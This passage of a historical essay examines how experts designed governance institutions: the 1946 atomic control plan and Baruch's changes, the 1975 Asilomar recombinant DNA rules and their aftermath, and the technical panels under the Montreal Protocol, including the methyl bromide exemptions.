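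The Authority would also develop atomic power and carry out research, including on bombs. The board hoped that interesting work would attract better scientists than a police force could, and that these scientists would recognise new dangers early. It gave little weight to the risk that a body promoting a technology would police it leniently. In 1974 Congress voted to split up the US Atomic Energy Commission, partly because it had both jobs.

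### Licensing the rest

The board wanted to leave everything else to governments, universities and companies. It considered radioactive tracers clearly safe. Doctors and scientists use these to follow a substance through a body or a chemical process. The board also accepted small research reactors and, with some supervision, power reactors that consumed "denatured" fuel. Denaturing meant adding another isotope of the same element, which would make the fuel unsuitable for bombs but still usable for power.

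The Authority would lease this fuel and approve the design of each reactor. A power reactor, for example, might have fixed iron or lead parts where an owner could otherwise insert uranium to breed plutonium. The Authority's engineers would visit to give technical advice and would notice anything odd. If they suspected a site they had no right to enter, the Authority might take its evidence to the International Court, which could ask the government to let them in.

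The classification rested mostly on physics, and the board expected it to change as knowledge improved. But the board did not settle who could move an activity from one list to the other. It saw that some changes might need the approval of every government, others only that of a UN body, and others only a decision by the Authority's staff. The choice among these procedures would have determined how much power the technical experts had.

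The physics also limited how much could be left to individual nations. Safe reactors would run on material made in dangerous ones, and the board calculated that each kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about a kilowatt from a dangerous one. The Authority would therefore produce about half the world's atomic power.

### The correction on denaturing

The State Department published the report on 28 March 1946, and people were soon discussing denaturing in public. Readers could not check the claim because the technical details were secret. Groves called together Manhattan Project scientists to consider it, and the State Department published their statement in a press release on 9 April. The twelve signatories included Oppenheimer and Thomas, who had written the report, and the physicists Hans Bethe and Luis Alvarez.

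They presented the statement as clearing up a misunderstanding, and they were right that the board had never claimed denaturing could provide adequate safety by itself. But they also changed the substance of the claim. The report had described denatured material as unusable for effective explosives by any known method unless somebody removed the added isotope. In the April statement, they conceded that in some cases a country could make a bomb from it anyway, though a much less effective one.

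The scientists also reconsidered how long it would take to remove the added isotope. Since both isotopes behave the same way chemically, a country would need a separation plant, like those at Oak Ridge but smaller. Building one and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years. A country that already had such a plant might need only months. Denaturing was meant to reduce the need for inspection, but it could guarantee a year's warning only if inspectors could be reasonably sure that there were no hidden separation plants.

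Zaidi and Dafoe write that denaturing is not technically possible. This is too sweeping for uranium, because a country would still have to enrich the diluted uranium used in most power reactors to make a bomb, but it is closer to true for plutonium. The technical experts were wrong, or at least overstated their case, within their own field. Such mistakes are relatively easy to correct, because other physicists can examine the claim, as they did here, issuing a revised estimate twelve days after publication. No similar group could have established how Stalin would respond to the plan.

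### Spreading the plants and staging the change

The board knew that a government might seize the Authority's plants on its territory. UN guards could offer only token resistance. The board therefore proposed to distribute plants and stockpiles among countries so that no country would gain much by seizing its own share. A seizure would warn the other countries, and they would have similar plants to use in response.

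Engineering partly determined how long the warning would be, since small stocks, diluted material and suitable plant designs would all slow down a country that wanted bombs. The warning's value depended on whether other governments would act on it. The board assumed that they would, or at least that a would-be aggressor would expect them to. The proposal would also have the uncomfortable side effect of putting plants capable of making bomb material in countries that had none.

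The last part of the plan dealt with the transition. The Authority would begin by surveying the world's uranium and taking control of it. It would take over the production plants later, and could leave research on explosives until last. The United States would release its secrets in the same order, as the Authority needed them. Acheson's committee estimated that even the first disclosures might cut as much as a year from a well-equipped rival's five-year effort. Meanwhile, the United States could go on making bombs until a date the plan did not set.

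The physics meant that control had to start with uranium, since controlling the later stages would mean little if countries had secret supplies of ore. But it did not determine when the United States should give up its bombs. The board wrote in the Acheson-Lilienthal report that the timing might decide whether governments accepted the plan but would not affect whether the plan worked, and left the timing to negotiators.

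This was a sensible division of labour for advisers who had only seven weeks, but it left out of the design the question most likely to prevent agreement. The Soviet Union would have to let foreign geologists search its territory while the United States still had a stock of bombs and the factories to make more. An authority cannot work if one of the two main powers refuses to join, however well the rest of it is designed.

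### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised earlier presidents, to present an American proposal to the UN commission. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), his speech of 14 June, kept the Authority, the distinction between dangerous and safe activities, the distribution of plants and the gradual transition. Baruch also said that the public seemed to have overestimated denaturing.

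Baruch's main addition was punishment. The board had explained how the world would detect a violation but not what would happen to the violator. Baruch listed offences that should carry fixed penalties, including possessing a bomb illegally, seizing one of the Authority's plants and interfering with its work. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto a penalty. Baruch insisted that no country should be able to veto its own punishment for these offences. He argued that a country which seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, which left too little time for a long debate.

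He had noticed a real gap, but his remedy probably would not have filled it. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the only real sanction against a great power would have been the threat of war, which countries could make with or without a vote in the Security Council. The demand still hurt the plan's prospects, because the Soviet Union was usually outvoted at the UN and relied on its veto. TIME reported that delegates who had warmly applauded the speech privately called this part "unrealistic".

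Baruch also loosened the board's rule on ownership. He asked for "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities, and said that control over uranium deposits should vary with local circumstances. Zaidi and Dafoe interpret this as handing mining and refining to private industry. The speech is less definite, but it still weakens the board's simplest safeguard. If private companies may mine uranium under the Authority's supervision, an inspector who finds a mine must again determine whether it is legal.

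### The Soviet reply and the vote

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a plan that reversed the order. Countries would first agree to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain. The United States would have had to give up its bombs before there was a tested system for detecting whether others were building them. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, historians generally believe that Moscow did not expect Washington to accept.

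Soviet scientists also had a part in the negotiations. The historian David Holloway describes newly released cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In October 1946 Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that the Soviet position was weak because the Soviet Union seemed to oppose verification altogether. Within a month Molotov proposed adding international inspection bodies to the Soviet offer, and Stalin approved. Skobeltsyn's advice probably helped make the Soviet case more presentable, but it did not bring the Soviet and American governments much closer, since the new bodies would have operated within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

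The commission voted on 30 December. The New York Herald Tribune's report, reprinted in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, gives the vote as ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote was only a recommendation to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it, and the plan was never adopted. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

### Did the design fail?

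Historians disagree about whether the plan was a missed opportunity. Chace (1996), in *Sharing the Atom Bomb*, treats Acheson's effort as a serious chance that might have prevented the Cold War, but that growing hostility between the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed. Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had several causes, each probably sufficient. The two governments distrusted each other, had conflicting interests around the world and, by mid-1946, were negotiating largely for propaganda.

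The evidence about the two leaders favours the second view. In August 1945, before anyone had written the American plan, Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Gromyko concluded forty years later that Stalin would not have given it up, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up American weapons either. According to an account by the Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman would indeed have kept them, at least without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not build a bomb. Gromyko's memory is imperfect evidence, and Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that historians have written much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones. But anyone who blames the design has to describe another that both governments would have accepted. Removing Baruch's clause on the veto would have met one Soviet objection, but the United States would still have given up its bombs only at the last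 stage. Moscow would have been satisfied if the bombs were destroyed first, which Washington would not have accepted.

The case is therefore poor evidence that engineers cannot design institutions. The board's lawyer and its theorist of organisations endorsed the same guesses about how states would behave as its physicist did. A man with long political experience controlled the final proposal, and it still did not produce an agreement. A diplomat or a Soviet specialist on the board might have pressed harder on the timing, but probably could not have changed the outcome.

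### The agency of 1957

In 1957 governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency, the model for later calls for an "IAEA for AI". It promotes peaceful uses of atomic energy and inspects nuclear sites, but mines, enrichment plants and reactors remain under national control. If it finds that a country has broken its commitments, it can report the matter to the Security Council, where the permanent members still have their vetoes. The Y-12 National Security Complex, a weapons plant at Oak Ridge, notes in a historical article that the agency relies on the methods the board rejected.

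The agency's record partly supports the board's fears. In the 1980s Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while the agency's inspectors were visiting its declared sites. Yet most countries with nuclear reactors have not built bombs, which is a better result than the board expected from inspection alone. The agency has had an easier task, because it mainly checks countries that have promised to do without nuclear weapons, while the board was trying to prevent an arms race between two great powers. The agency's founders let both powers keep their bombs.

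## Biologists write the rules for recombinant DNA

The atomic board's plan never came into force. But in 1975 a group of biologists voted on safety rules they had drafted for their own research, and an American agency adopted the rules the next day.

The rules covered recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining DNA from different organisms. In the early 1970s, biochemists in California learned to cut DNA with enzymes and splice a piece into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA found in bacteria. A bacterium carrying the plasmid copies the foreign piece when it multiplies, which biologists call cloning. Most biologists cloned DNA in *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*). Because some strains live in the human gut, they worried that an altered bacterium might escape from a laboratory and spread a gene from a tumour virus, for example.

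### The letter of 1974

In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Fredrickson (1991) traces the dispute to an experiment that the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned in 1971. Berg wanted to join bacterial DNA to the DNA of a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and then put the result into *E. coli*. He postponed the second step after another biologist telephoned to object. Two years later, scientists at a conference in New Hampshire heard how easily the new enzymes joined DNA and asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy put Berg in charge.

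His committee replied with a public letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asking scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The members also called for an international meeting and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee to write guidelines. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". The pause had no legal force, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, scientists universally observed it.

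### Who came to Asilomar

The meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Berg drew up the final guest list. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, records 155 participants, 21 of them journalists. Nearly all the others were scientists who did recombinant DNA research, were considering it or knew something about its hazards. A few lawyers also attended.

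Even among the scientists, most knew how to splice DNA but few had studied how diseases spread. In Ballantyne's terms, many of the molecular biologists were trespassing on a neighbouring science. When one working group presented a detailed classification of hazards, Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, asked which of its members had handled organisms that could cause one. The members admitted they had too little experience. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, later regretted that nobody had invited ecologists.

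The biologists also had an interest in the outcome, because they wanted to do the experiments. The law professor Alexander Capron recalled in Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) that participants queued for a payphone during breaks, mostly to tell colleagues about the latest advances. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted the pause to end without categorical restrictions. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg feared that recommendations would become legislation.

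On the third evening, the lawyers described what might happen if the scientists failed to agree. Roger Dworkin explained how injured people could sue and suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with the final say over the rules. Fredrickson writes that this strengthened the scientists' resolve to finish the job themselves. The organisers spent the night drafting a statement, which the participants debated section by section the next morning. Just before lunch, Berg called for a vote on the whole statement. Only four or five people opposed it, among them Stanley Cohen, who protested that he could not support something without seeing its wording. The lawyers probably did a good deal to get the technical rules adopted, though they had written none of them.

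### Matching containment to hazard

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published the final version of their statement, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, in June 1975. Its main principle was that the strength of containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. It defined four levels of containment, each adding precautions to those below it. AI companies later borrowed this principle of matching containment to risk for their own graded safety levels.

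| Level | Experiments it was meant for | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that researchers can assess accurately and expect to be minimal | Laboratory coats, prompt disinfection, no eating or smoking |
| Low | New kinds of organism that seem unlikely to be more harmful or harder to treat | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, access for laboratory staff only, safety cabinets for work that produces airborne droplets |
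| Moderate | A significant potential to cause disease or ecological disruption | Gloves, air pressure kept low so that air flows inwards, weakened bacteria and carriers |
| High | Potentially severe harm to workers or the public | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of exhaust air and waste, rigorously tested bacteria and carriers |

The scheme combined physical containment, such as air locks, with biological containment. Biological containment meant using bacteria too delicate to live outside the laboratory, and carriers (the plasmids or viruses that take DNA into a cell) that could grow only in chosen bacteria. Suppose one bacterium in a thousand gets out of the room, and one in a million of those survives outside. Then about one in a billion will both escape and survive. If the researcher switches to bacteria a thousand times less likely to survive, fewer will escape and survive even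 if the room is much leakier. This holds only if the bacteria are as delicate as the researcher believes, so the organisers insisted on rigorous tests of the bacteria before anyone relied on them.

A biologist who wants to clone random fragments of mouse DNA in *E. coli*, for example, must start at the moderate level with weakened bacteria and carriers. A mouse is warm-blooded, so its DNA is more likely than a frog's to contain hidden viruses that could infect people, and at first nobody knows what each fragment contains. After fully characterising a fragment, the biologist may switch to ordinary carriers in the same laboratory, or move to a low-risk laboratory once safer carriers become available. The same experiment with frog DNA could start in a low-risk laboratory, with the safest carriers then available. If the DNA is known to contain the gene for a toxin, the biologist should not clone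 it for now.

Biologists needed technical knowledge to make these distinctions, but they were still largely guessing. The organisers conceded that estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive at first" and expected to revise them.

### A condition of funding

The new NIH committee, soon known as the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, met the day after the conference closed. It adopted the participants' provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. Singer, one of the Asilomar organisers, wrote that the committee then worked intensively for a year and a half on full guidelines, which NIH issued on 23 June 1976. The guidelines labelled the levels of physical containment P1 to P4. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Talbot, 1983) reports that they also assigned each type of experiment a level of biological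 containment. According to a summary of NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*, the Asilomar recommendations would have allowed research under looser conditions than the guidelines did.

NIH could impose these rules quickly because it made them a condition of its funding. They bound its own laboratories, its grant-holders and its contractors. Other federal agencies later agreed to require the same of researchers they funded, but the guidelines were not law (Congressional Research Service, 1982). A company that took no federal money could ignore them. Members of Congress proposed bills to regulate the research, but none became law. The gap in coverage was small in 1976, when universities did most of the work. It grew quickly because, as *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) reports, commercial uses soon made up 95 per cent or more of the total.

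The arrangement also made NIH responsible for restraining research that it funded and wanted to succeed, a conflict much like the Atomic Energy Commission's. But NIH was a convenient choice because it had the experts and already dealt with the laboratories. The strictness of the 1976 guidelines is also evidence that NIH did not simply do what its grant-holders wanted. However, a committee made up mostly of biomedical researchers drew up the guidelines, and Fredrickson, who approved them, was director of the agency that awarded the grants.

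The biologists paid much less attention to enforcement than to hazards. The draft statement at Asilomar had a section on compliance, but the participants never discussed it. The organisers left it out of the published version, partly because it applied mainly to American institutions, and sent the Academy an outline of a possible monitoring system instead.

### What the agenda left out

The organisers had limited the conference to safety. Cobb (2025) points out in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that participants did not discuss biological weapons, apparently because a recent treaty had dealt with them. The Soviet Union had already begun a secret weapons programme, and members of its delegation at Asilomar were involved in it.

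The participants did not debate commercial use either. Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed a key cloning technique and signed the 1974 letter, were the inventors on a patent application their universities had filed that year. Berg was horrified to learn of it a few weeks before the conference. Cobb thinks if others had found out, they would have seen the whole exercise as a way of getting rich.

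The programme listed "ethical and legal concerns", but this mostly meant the lawyers' session. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the research alone and that the pause should continue until the public had a say. The organisers handed out copies but held no formal discussion of the letter.

The narrow agenda probably made agreement possible in three and a half days, and biologists had no special authority on patents or weapons anyway. But when they voted that "the pause is over", they decided the research would go ahead without first hearing from anyone with a different view of its purpose.

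### The citizens of Cambridge

The first serious challenge from outside came in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned a P3 laboratory. Some Harvard biologists objected, a local newspaper reported their fears, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called public hearings. He asked why anyone would do such work in one of the most densely populated cities in the country. Vellucci enjoyed fighting Harvard, but he was also asking whether the people living around a laboratory should help decide what went on inside it, which the biologists at Asilomar had hardly considered. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports that in July 1976 the city council voted five to four for a three-month moratorium on experiments requiring P3 or P4 containment. It also voted to create a review board.

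James Sullivan, the city manager, chose the members and explained his reasons in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). He rejected a board of scientists because scientists disagreed about the hazards and most people who understood the subject already had a view on it. He also rejected a board of supporters and opponents with some neutral members, because the two sides would spend their time trying to sway the neutral members. Instead he appointed residents, including a nurse, a nun, a structural engineer, a specialist in infectious diseases and a businessman who had been mayor. They could hire scientific consultants and request reports from the biohazard committees at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

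In January 1977 the board recommended allowing P3 research under the NIH guidelines with extra conditions, and the council made its proposals law the next month. The city banned P4 work and created its own biohazards committee to oversee those at the universities. It also required safety training for workers and, according to the National Library of Medicine, seats for laboratory technicians on the universities' committees. The residents kept most of the biologists' technical rules and focused on who would oversee them. The Harvard Crimson reported that George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard scientists on opposite sides of the dispute, both admired the board's work.

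Other biologists were less happy. David Baltimore, an Asilomar organiser, complained to MIT that the city forbade research that NIH allowed. Harvard's biologists had to borrow space elsewhere until their laboratory was ready.

Local rules may have helped later biotechnology companies. When Biogen looked for an American site in 1980, an executive preferred Cambridge partly because the political battle there was over. A rival, the Genetics Institute, tried neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules, and gave up after residents objected. Scheffler concludes that predictable regulation attracted investment. It can't have been the only attraction, because both firms wanted to be near Harvard or MIT, and California's industry grew quickly while some of its companies avoided towns with strict rules.

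### Looser rules and a new job for the committee

Outsiders eventually joined the NIH committee too. By 1983, Talbot reports, it consisted of scientists and laypeople, with non-voting representatives from many federal agencies.

By then the committee had much less to do. At a meeting in Falmouth in 1977, scientists concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous gut germ. One of the Asilomar working groups had made similar calculations, but the participants had too little time to absorb them. Lifting the restrictions proved harder than imposing them, and NIH did not substantially relax them until the end of 1978. *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* describes how the committee was running out of work by 1982 and then began reviewing experiments that transferred genes into people. In 1996 NIH proposed to abolish the committee. After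 objections, NIH kept a smaller one without the power to approve experiments, and in 2019 turned it into a panel that advises on new biotechnologies.

### The argument over self-regulation

Defenders of this approach emphasise its speed and flexibility. The 1974 letter led to working rules in seven months, and NIH could change them without waiting for Congress. *Pathogen Security* adds that institutions without government funding also adopted the rules, and that scientists avoided restrictive legislation by acting first.

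Defenders also cite the absence of any known disaster. This is weak evidence, because if the experiments were harmless, much looser rules would have produced the same record. Fredrickson himself argued against judging the conference by accidents that did not happen. It is fairer to ask whether the biologists acted sensibly on what they knew. They did at least accept delays to their own work because of a risk they could not measure.

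Critics saw the same speed and flexibility as a way for scientists to keep control. GMWatch, a group that campaigns against genetic engineering, quotes Baltimore describing the coming conference in 1974 as a way of "avoiding governmental responses". Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that scientific self-regulation can win the public's acquiescence for a while but has ultimately bred distrust. Defining the risk as the escape of bacteria made molecular biologists the obvious people to address it, which they would not have been if the question had been who should own the technique. However, the charge of evading government goes too far, since Berg's committee had asked a government agency to write the guidelines.

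About 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference. The historian Luis Campos, one of the organisers, told them that people remember the original conference as a model of responsible self-government, a needless disruption of research, or an elitist attempt to escape oversight (Clark 2025, *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*). Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist, told Michigan Public that leaving the matter to experts was right in 1975, when very few people could do such work. He no longer thinks that researchers alone should decide, because the tools are now cheap and widespread.

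The organisers had invited social scientists, policymakers, activists and Indigenous people, and had put biological weapons on the agenda. The participants produced 27 statements, called "entreaties", each needing support from only about a tenth of them. Cobb contrasts this with 1975, when the participants had one limited aim and could settle it by a vote. A wider membership can still reach a decision. The Cambridge board, which had no molecular biologists, reached one in about five months, but Sullivan had given it a single question to answer.

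## Technical panels under the ozone treaty

After agreeing the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer in the late 1980s, governments began putting a long series of questions to engineers, each as narrow as the one the Cambridge residents had to answer. They asked whether a particular industry could do without a particular chemical, by when, and at what cost. The governments themselves decided what to do with the answers.

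Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would destroy this ozone. Manufacturers used CFCs in spray cans, refrigerators and foams because the gases hardly react with anything, which also lets them survive long enough to reach the ozone layer. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but other uses kept growing. In Montreal in September 1987, governments agreed that richer countries would halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. These countries would also freeze their use of halons, related gases used to put out fires.

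Bargaining rather than science determined the treaty's terms, according to Edward Parson, who wrote a history of it (cited in Gareau, 2010, *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out*). Neither figure came from a model of the atmosphere. British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, but the delegates agreed to leave it out of their discussions. They argued a good deal about whether European or American producers would keep their export markets. Diplomats and lawyers did most of this work, although Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), who pushed the talks along, had been a microbiologist.

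### How the treaty works

The delegates did not know how strict the limits needed to be, so they required governments to review them at least every four years and to convene panels of experts beforehand. The first four panels, organised in 1988, covered atmospheric science, the effects of ozone loss, technology and economics. The last two later merged into the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel. The drafters could write the review requirement without knowing chemistry, but they had to expect that the first limits would be wrong and know that governments put off awkward reviews unless a treaty sets a date.

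The technology panel's organisers decided that most of the knowledge they needed was inside companies. They set up a group for each type of use, such as refrigeration, solvents, foams and aerosols, and these groups became the technical options committees. Most of the first members worked for companies that used CFCs. Until 1990, the organisers excluded companies that made CFCs, because negotiators remembered years of obstruction.

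Members serve as individuals and may not take instructions from an employer or a government. They meet without observers, try to reach consensus and record minority views. UNEP's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* state that the panel "does not evaluate policy issues and does not recommend policy". A committee of engineers could therefore report that factories would be able to stop cleaning circuit boards with CFCs by a certain year, but could not recommend that governments require them to do so.

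Governments can then change the treaty in two ways. They need an amendment to add a chemical, and it binds only the countries that ratify it. They need only an "adjustment" to tighten the limits on a chemical already listed, and it takes effect automatically. In London in 1990, for example, they used adjustments to speed up the existing cuts and an amendment to add ten more CFCs and two solvents.

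The original treaty allowed a two-thirds majority to pass an adjustment if the countries in that majority accounted for half of the world's consumption. In practice, governments have always negotiated until nobody objected. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026*, they had never taken a vote under the Protocol. The adjustment procedure, which is part of treaty law, made the engineers' reports much more useful because governments could change a limit in response to a new finding without waiting for some two hundred national ratifications.

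Trade specialists contributed the rules against countries that stayed out of the treaty. Members had to stop importing the listed chemicals from non-members after one year, and products containing them after about four. A country that hoped to profit by making CFCs outside the treaty would lose most of its customers. To avoid a complaint under world trade rules, the delegates treated any country that obeyed the limits as a member, whether or not it had signed. In November 2025 members imposed trade restrictions on a fellow member for the first time, suspending North Korea's right to trade in hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), substitutes that damage ozone less than CFCs do.

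Poorer countries had used few CFCs and saw little reason to pay for a problem that others had caused. The 1987 treaty gave them ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 governments added a Multilateral Fund to pay the extra costs of complying, known as "incremental costs". If a refrigerator factory needs new machines to do without CFCs, the Fund can pay for the machines but not for the rest of the factory. Diplomats negotiated this bargain and gave richer and poorer countries equal numbers of seats on the Fund's executive committee. Engineers and accountants have to work out what the machines should cost.

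### Why the companies' engineers helped

In 1979 two studies estimated how far the United States could cut its use of CFCs. The Rand Corporation concluded that 25 per cent was the most that could be cut at any price, and a National Academy of Sciences committee put the limit at 50 per cent. Both had consulted industry. Ten years later, engineers from the same industries began telling governments that cuts could go further and faster than the treaty required, and most of their estimates turned out to be accurate or slightly cautious.

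Parson explained why companies had become more willing to help in a 2002 article for Issues in Science and Technology, *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*. In 1979, a company that helped officials find substitutes for CFCs made a restriction on itself more likely. By 1989 the restriction existed and governments were talking about tightening it. The United States had already banned CFC sprays, the easiest use to replace, so American companies quickly needed substitutes for other uses in order to comply. A committee of leading engineers from many firms, protected from antitrust law, could solve problems that even the largest company could not solve alone. Members also learned where the market was going and enjoyed working with their best competitors.

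These motives could have produced biased advice, since a company that sold one substitute would want the committee to recommend it. The organisers therefore chose members who had different interests but enough shared expertise to notice when one of them was exaggerating. A committee on solvents might include someone selling a water-based cleaner, someone selling a rival chemical and a manufacturer who would have to pay for either.

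The halon committee shows what such people could contribute. At first its members could not agree that the world could do without halons, and they proposed a 60 per cent cut. But companies put out fires with only a small fraction of the halon they bought. A fire-protection engineer would know this, but an atmospheric chemist or a treaty lawyer probably would not. Companies could avoid unnecessary releases and draw on the large amount already stored in equipment. Richer countries stopped producing halons by the end of 1993, before good substitutes existed for every use. Halon has been hard to replace in some uses, and governments were still discussing its use in civil aircraft in July 2026.

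The ozone hole alarmed the public between 1979 and 1989, so the contrast between those years does not cleanly test Parson's explanation. Companies had also had longer to look for substitutes, although DuPont and ICI, two of the largest producers, stopped their research in 1981. Differences among the panel's projects are better evidence for Parson's explanation. Few good experts took part in projects where members thought they could block further limits, and the resulting reports were weak. Members also withheld information when the answer might determine whether particular companies succeeded or failed.

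### Methyl bromide

Methyl bromide, which farmers use to sterilise soil before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes, destroys ozone. The United States used about 25,000 tonnes in 1991, almost 40 per cent of the world total. Governments added the chemical to the treaty in 1992, at first only freezing its use, and a new technical options committee began to study the alternatives. The table lists the committee's findings, as Gareau reports them, and the governments' subsequent decisions for richer countries.

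| Date | What the committee reported | What governments decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1994–95 | No alternative was ready for less than 10 per cent of use. Most members thought a 50 per cent cut was feasible by 2001, but some said 100 per cent and others only a few per cent | Cuts of 25 per cent by 2001 and 50 per cent by 2005 |
| 1997 | A 75 per cent cut was possible | Cuts of 25 per cent by 1999, 50 per cent by 2001 and 70 per cent by 2003, then an end to use in 2005, except for "critical uses" |
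| 2003 | Alternatives were technically and economically feasible for all strawberries and tomatoes | In March 2004, exemptions of almost 10,000 tonnes for American growers in 2005 |

The first two rows show the adjustment procedure working. The 70 per cent cut required the United States to go from about 25,000 tonnes to 7,500. It had nearly done so a year early, with Americans using 7,674 tonnes in 2002, according to official data cited by the campaign group PANNA. The exemptions then allowed them to use more in 2005, the year use was supposed to end, than they had in 2002.

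Critics blamed experts who were too close to the industry. The producers of methyl bromide had seats on the committee from the start, and unlike the CFC producers they had no substitutes to sell. They and many users fought to have the 1994 report say that there were no alternatives, and attacked it when it said otherwise. Parson wrote that the panel's leaders met the obstruction over methyl bromide that they had once feared from CFC producers. The panel later recommended a smaller committee and closer attention to members' commercial interests.

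By June 2004 the committee had shrunk from 65 members to 39. UNEP's *Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee* (2004) lists only two people from fumigation companies and one from a fumigation association. Twenty members worked for government research institutes or regulators. Five of these worked for the US Department of Agriculture or the Environmental Protection Agency, and the US government was asking for the largest exemptions. Members had to withdraw from discussing a request if they had helped prepare it or had a financial or professional interest in the result.

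The experts had less power over exemptions than the critics supposed. A government sent in its request by the end of January. The committee checked whether feasible alternatives existed, whether growers were using as little as possible, whether old stocks could meet the need and whether anyone was trying to develop substitutes. It asked for missing information, and the panel then recommended the request or said that it could not. Governments discussed the report in the summer, the committee revised it, and governments decided at their annual meeting.

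The weak point was the legal definition of which uses of methyl bromide could be exempted. Governments had allowed exemptions for CFCs only where a use was necessary for health, safety or the functioning of society. For methyl bromide, the requesting government had to find only that going without it would cause a "significant market disruption". The European Union wanted stricter wording but failed to get it. Governments also could not agree on how expensive an alternative had to be before it counted as unfeasible. The panel suggested a threshold in dollars per kilogram, adjusted for the damage to ozone, but governments did not adopt it.

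American officials used this latitude to answer the committee's finding on strawberries and tomatoes with studies of particular growing areas and an economic analysis partly funded by the California Strawberry Commission. The analysis showed that some growers would lose sales to competitors elsewhere. That may well have been true, but whether it justified damage to the ozone layer was not a technical question. When other governments resisted in November 2003, the American delegate warned that refusal could "shatter the fragile coalition" supporting the treaty at home.

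Experts close to the industry probably did make the committee's early reports vaguer and the first cuts smaller. But their influence does not explain the later exemptions well, because those went far beyond what the committee's findings supported. Diplomats had written a test for exemptions that a determined government could pass, and the United States, the treaty's most powerful member, was determined to pass it. The exemptions did shrink, with those for the United States falling to a little over 5,000 tonnes in 2007. The Environmental Protection Agency's *List of Critical Uses* includes ginger, tobacco and turf among the uses that lost their exemptions as many growers moved to alternatives.

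### Was ozone an easy case?

Gareau uses methyl bromide to argue that the treaty succeeded with CFCs mainly because it suited the largest producers. Few companies made CFCs, and the biggest could afford to develop substitutes that smaller rivals could not. Some substitutes earned up to ten times as much as CFCs had. The three smallest American producers had all sold their businesses by 1989. Scientists could also measure the harm, and officials could count the tonnes produced.

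Much of this is right, but the limits themselves helped to create the substitutes that made later limits easy. Gareau accepts that no substitute could fully replace CFCs in 1987, and that DuPont changed its position only once it expected regulation. Governments had also faced the same chemicals and the same few producers for a decade before 1987 without agreeing on anything binding.

Ozone was also easier because, once governments had chosen to eliminate a chemical, each remaining problem came close to what Simon called well structured. This advantage matters more for anyone who wants to copy the panels. Engineers could test whether a refrigerator still kept food cold without CFCs. Nobody asked them to decide how much richer countries owed poorer ones, which they could not have tested. For climate change, Parson recommended committees for pieces of the problem, such as the efficiency of household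 appliances, rather than a copy of the whole system. He left out gas turbines because efficiency there decides which company wins, so engineers would be unlikely to share what they knew.

### The panel today

At a meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, in 2016, governments extended the treaty to limit hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), substitutes that do not harm ozone but strongly warm the climate. The panel has five technical options committees (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025), and governments are considering how to reorganise them. The methyl bromide committee was still judging requests for exemptions in May 2024.

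Members publish a declaration of interests every year. Marta Pizano, for example, who co-chairs both the panel and its methyl bromide committee, states in UNEP's *Methyl Bromide TOC Members* that she often works as a consultant for the agencies that carry out the treaty's projects. The panel's experts also help delegates while they negotiate draft decisions, so giving advice and writing policy are less separate than the terms of reference suggest.

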